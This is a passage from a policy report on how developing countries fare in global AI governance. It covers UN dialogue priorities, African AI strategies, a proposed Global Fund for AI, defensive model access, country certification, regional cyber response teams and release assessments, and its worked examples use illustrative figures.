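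Priorities at the Dialogue also differed. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), people and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These priorities can overlap. For example, a course that teaches engineers to secure a water company's network builds capacity and makes people safer.

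The abstract of the co-chairs' summary, published on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, lists four areas of agreement: AI's benefits, unequal capacity, human rights and international cooperation. It mentions child protection but not biological or cyber attacks. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker did ask for compatible rules on cybersecurity, testing and incident reporting, which countries could introduce at a pace that suits their capacity.

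The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members serving in a personal capacity, eight of them listed under African countries. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. In its July 2026 report, the panel warns that advanced AI may let novices misuse cyber tools and biotechnology. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

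The panel's executive summary says many AI harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people, but it does not estimate how much worse an attack would be in a developing country. The panel could investigate that in later reports, but its mandate prevents it from telling governments what to do. Bengio and Ressa also declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

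Developing countries have kept asking for a greater say in AI governance. At a Security Council session in September 2026, Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN that month, compared with five in 2022. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

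### Why some governments give these risks low priority

Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated how much each strategy emphasised development and safety. All 14 scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, while Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low. The rest were in between.

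Leaders' public statements can differ from what their officials write. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that his country's "slumber" worries him more than AI does.

The ratings depend on Iluobe and Selvan's judgement, and they measure what governments say rather than what they do. The sample also leaves out most African countries, which have no AI strategy. More importantly for this report, the study leaves biological attacks out of both its categories of safety problems, which are near-term problems, such as disinformation and cybercrime, and long-term ones, such as concentrated power and AI systems that escape human control. African governments do discuss cybersecurity, but the study provides little direct evidence about biological attacks. NTI's earlier review found that no AI strategy in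 the Global South addressed biosecurity.

A government that cannot keep its hospitals running may reasonably put off worrying about an attack that has never happened. Iluobe and Selvan think a lack of money only partly explains this, because some AI harms have already arrived and technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent. They also point out that familiar problems are easier to regulate. A deepfake of a politician, for example, has an identifiable victim, who may be a member of the government.

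Having little influence over global AI rules is another good reason for a government to give them low priority, even if it takes the danger seriously. Suppose a safer release policy would save a country $100 million in expected damage, but the country has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the policy. Trying to change it is worth only $100,000 to the country. If the same officials could prevent $5 million of damage by making ministries back up their files, they should start with the backups.

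### The objection that catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think the focus on catastrophic attacks reflects the worries of rich countries. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that institutions in the Global North have defined AI security around the most powerful models. Meanwhile, governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America import surveillance systems that help police suppress dissent, and biometric systems that wrongly exclude people from services. These tools need far less computing power than a leading language model, so rules based on computing power don't cover them.

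Gupta and Reddie also object that such rules make it harder for developing countries to build their own AI. A country that cannot buy enough chips has to rent foreign models and becomes more dependent on foreign companies. The safety policy then puts its people at a disadvantage while giving them little protection from the AI systems already used against them.

The African Union's priorities support part of this argument. Its 2024 strategy covers electronic waste, water use by data centres, bias, unemployment, misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Okolo and Raji link the environmental concerns to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The priorities reflect harms people have lived through rather than ignorance of more serious risks.

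But the critics' argument is mainly about which systems to regulate and whose suffering counts. Gupta and Reddie themselves define a system as weaponised if it can design new pathogens or produce attacks on unknown software flaws. They do not claim such systems are harmless to developing countries.

Whether attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to present harms depends on the forum. Present harms received plenty of attention at the G7 and the UN Dialogue, which both covered child safety. The American rules for access before release focus much more on national security. The danger of displacement is greatest when both problems compete for the same scarce money or officials, for instance if a data-protection office with six employees had to move three of them to assess foreign AI models.

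Representation is harder to solve, because a government that uses AI to watch its critics does not represent them in governance forums. A seat could even help that government present surveillance as a defence against hackers, as some states have tried to do with the UN cybercrime convention. Human-rights groups and independent researchers therefore need access to these forums too.

### A Global Fund for AI

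The UN advisory body proposed a Global Fund for AI in 2024. The fund would pay for shared computing power, testing tools, data and research, so that people in countries without large AI companies could build and check systems. UN members then asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding of such work.

In February 2026 António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, computing power and related needs, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. In his speech he named no donor and no existing pledge, so the $3 billion is a request. In September 2024 Google had announced $120 million for AI education and training, but through its own fund.

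Divided equally among the 118 countries, $3 billion would come to about $25 million each, as much as the United States promised Costa Rica for cyber defence after the 2022 ransomware attacks. That could help a small country substantially, but Guterres' list doesn't mention hospital networks or disease laboratories. Universities and software companies would gain more than a clinic with unpatched machines if most of the money were spent on computing power.

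The fund is most likely to fail because it relies on voluntary contributions. Rich governments have cut health aid, and companies prefer to pay for training on their own products. Donors might give more if the fund set aside part of its money for urgent security work and paid only for results someone could check, such as working backups. Recipients would also have more reason to trust the fund if they had an equal vote on spending, as they do in the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

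### Defensive access in exchange for security commitments

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a global roadmap with annexes for governments to negotiate. One part would link governance to equitable access. Applied to defensive models, the exchange could work as follows:

1. A country's cyber response team promises to protect its accounts, report any theft and install urgent fixes by a deadline.
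2. A developer gives the team access to a model through a scheme like the one that replaced Project Glasswing.
3. An outside auditor checks each year that both sides have done what they promised.

The developer would pay to run the model, and a rich government or a fund could pay for the auditor and extra engineers. Countries that write their own tax or banking software would gain most, provided they have staff to fix the flaws. Other countries would benefit from fewer leaks of powerful tools.

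Offering countries access to AI models in exchange for commitments works only if the access is reliable. Suppose a year's access is worth $1 million to a country and keeping its commitments costs $600,000. If there is a 50 percent chance that the US government will block access before the country can use it, the expected benefit falls to $500,000, which is less than the cost, and the country should refuse. The June 2026 export order gives countries reason to fear such a block. A multi-year contract approved in advance by the US government would help more than access to a more powerful model.

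If a country misses its patching deadlines because it has too few engineers, punishing it by suspending its access leaves its hospitals less protected. The auditor could send help first, and the developer could suspend access only for stolen accounts or deliberate misuse.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries instead of individual companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforces them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The standards could cover dangerous model releases and, in principle, the screening of DNA orders.

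The plan gives governments a strong reason to regulate their own companies. In aviation, a country can similarly restrict flights by foreign airlines if their home government supervises safety badly. The ozone treaty also used trade restrictions successfully.

The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, is a less comfortable precedent. In an IMF study, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on its "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Most listed countries are developing countries. Listing is effective as pressure, but it can hurt countries that lack inspectors as much as those that refuse to act.

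If certification costs a government $5 million a year, a country that earns $50 million in profit from the affected exports will want to join. One that earns $2 million will stay out unless someone pays at least $3 million of the cost. Exporters in the certified countries would gain from reduced competition, so their governments might be slow to offer that money.

Violations would also be hard to detect. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but cannot easily tell whether a factory used an unapproved AI model to design a shirt. And if the United States or China rejected the organisation, few countries could afford to stop trading with that country. Certification is therefore better suited to a small number of countries with leading developers or large data centres than to all 193 UN members at once.

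### Regional institutes and response teams

Small countries could share the specialists they cannot each afford. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed day and night takes at least five employees once holidays are included. A team with two people always on duty needs ten. If each of the 55 countries without an active cyber response team hired a team of ten, they would need 550 people in total. Eleven regional teams of 20, each serving five countries, would need 220.

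Southeast Asia has begun to do this. Its governments opened a regional response centre in Singapore in October 2024, and Singapore committed about $10 million over ten years to run it. The amount is small, but unlike the Global Fund's $3 billion, it comes from a named payer. Poorer regions may have no member as rich as Singapore, and would then need an outside donor to pay salaries every year.

A regional institute could also test AI models under local conditions. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to Africa, partly because languages and infrastructure differ. Advice that is safe for a modern power grid might cause an outage on an old one. Chatham House also favours regional groups because they can agree on common methods without waiting for everyone.

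Neighbouring countries do not always trust one another, however. The hackers who spied on Tajikistan's railway apparently had links to Kazakhstan, so Tajik officials might refuse to send their network records to a Central Asian team. A regional team also needs someone inside each ministry who can disconnect a server at its request, at any hour. Sharing a team would work best among countries with good relations and similar systems, and each would still need a few engineers of its own.

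### Release assessments that count harm in weaker states

A developer could estimate the harm from releasing a model in poorly defended countries as well as at home. This would answer the LessWrong essay's complaint that a model the United States can cope with may still be too dangerous elsewhere. For attacks on essential services, the calculation could be:

extra harm = extra attacks × people affected by each attack × days without service

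The developer would work this out for each group of countries and add the results. The figures below are invented.

| | Extra attacks a year | People affected by each | Days without service | Person-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with many engineers | 20 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 million |
| Countries with few engineers | 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 5 million |

A developer that considered only the well-defended countries would miss five-sixths of the harm. Halving the outages in those countries would save 500,000 person-days, while sending engineers to the other countries to cut their outages from ten days to four would save 3 million. The developer might therefore release the model on schedule but pay for repair crews first.

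A fair assessment also has to count benefits. The same model might help a small bank find security flaws in its own systems or help a nurse diagnose a patient, and delaying the model would postpone both. If assessments ignored these benefits, companies could use concern for poor countries as an excuse to deny them useful products.

The developer would pay for the assessment and any delay, so it would have a reason to choose optimistic figures. Those figures would be hard to challenge because nobody collects reliable data on how long outages last in most countries. A developer that publishes open-weight models could also skip the assessment, and attackers would use its model instead. A legal requirement in the United States and China would cover most leading developers, but neither government has much incentive to delay its own companies to protect people abroad.

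The 30 days of access the US government can already receive would be a practical time for such a review, if American officials shared what they learned with the countries at risk. A company could start sooner by publishing the outage lengths it assumed, so that power companies in Kenya or Malawi could correct them.
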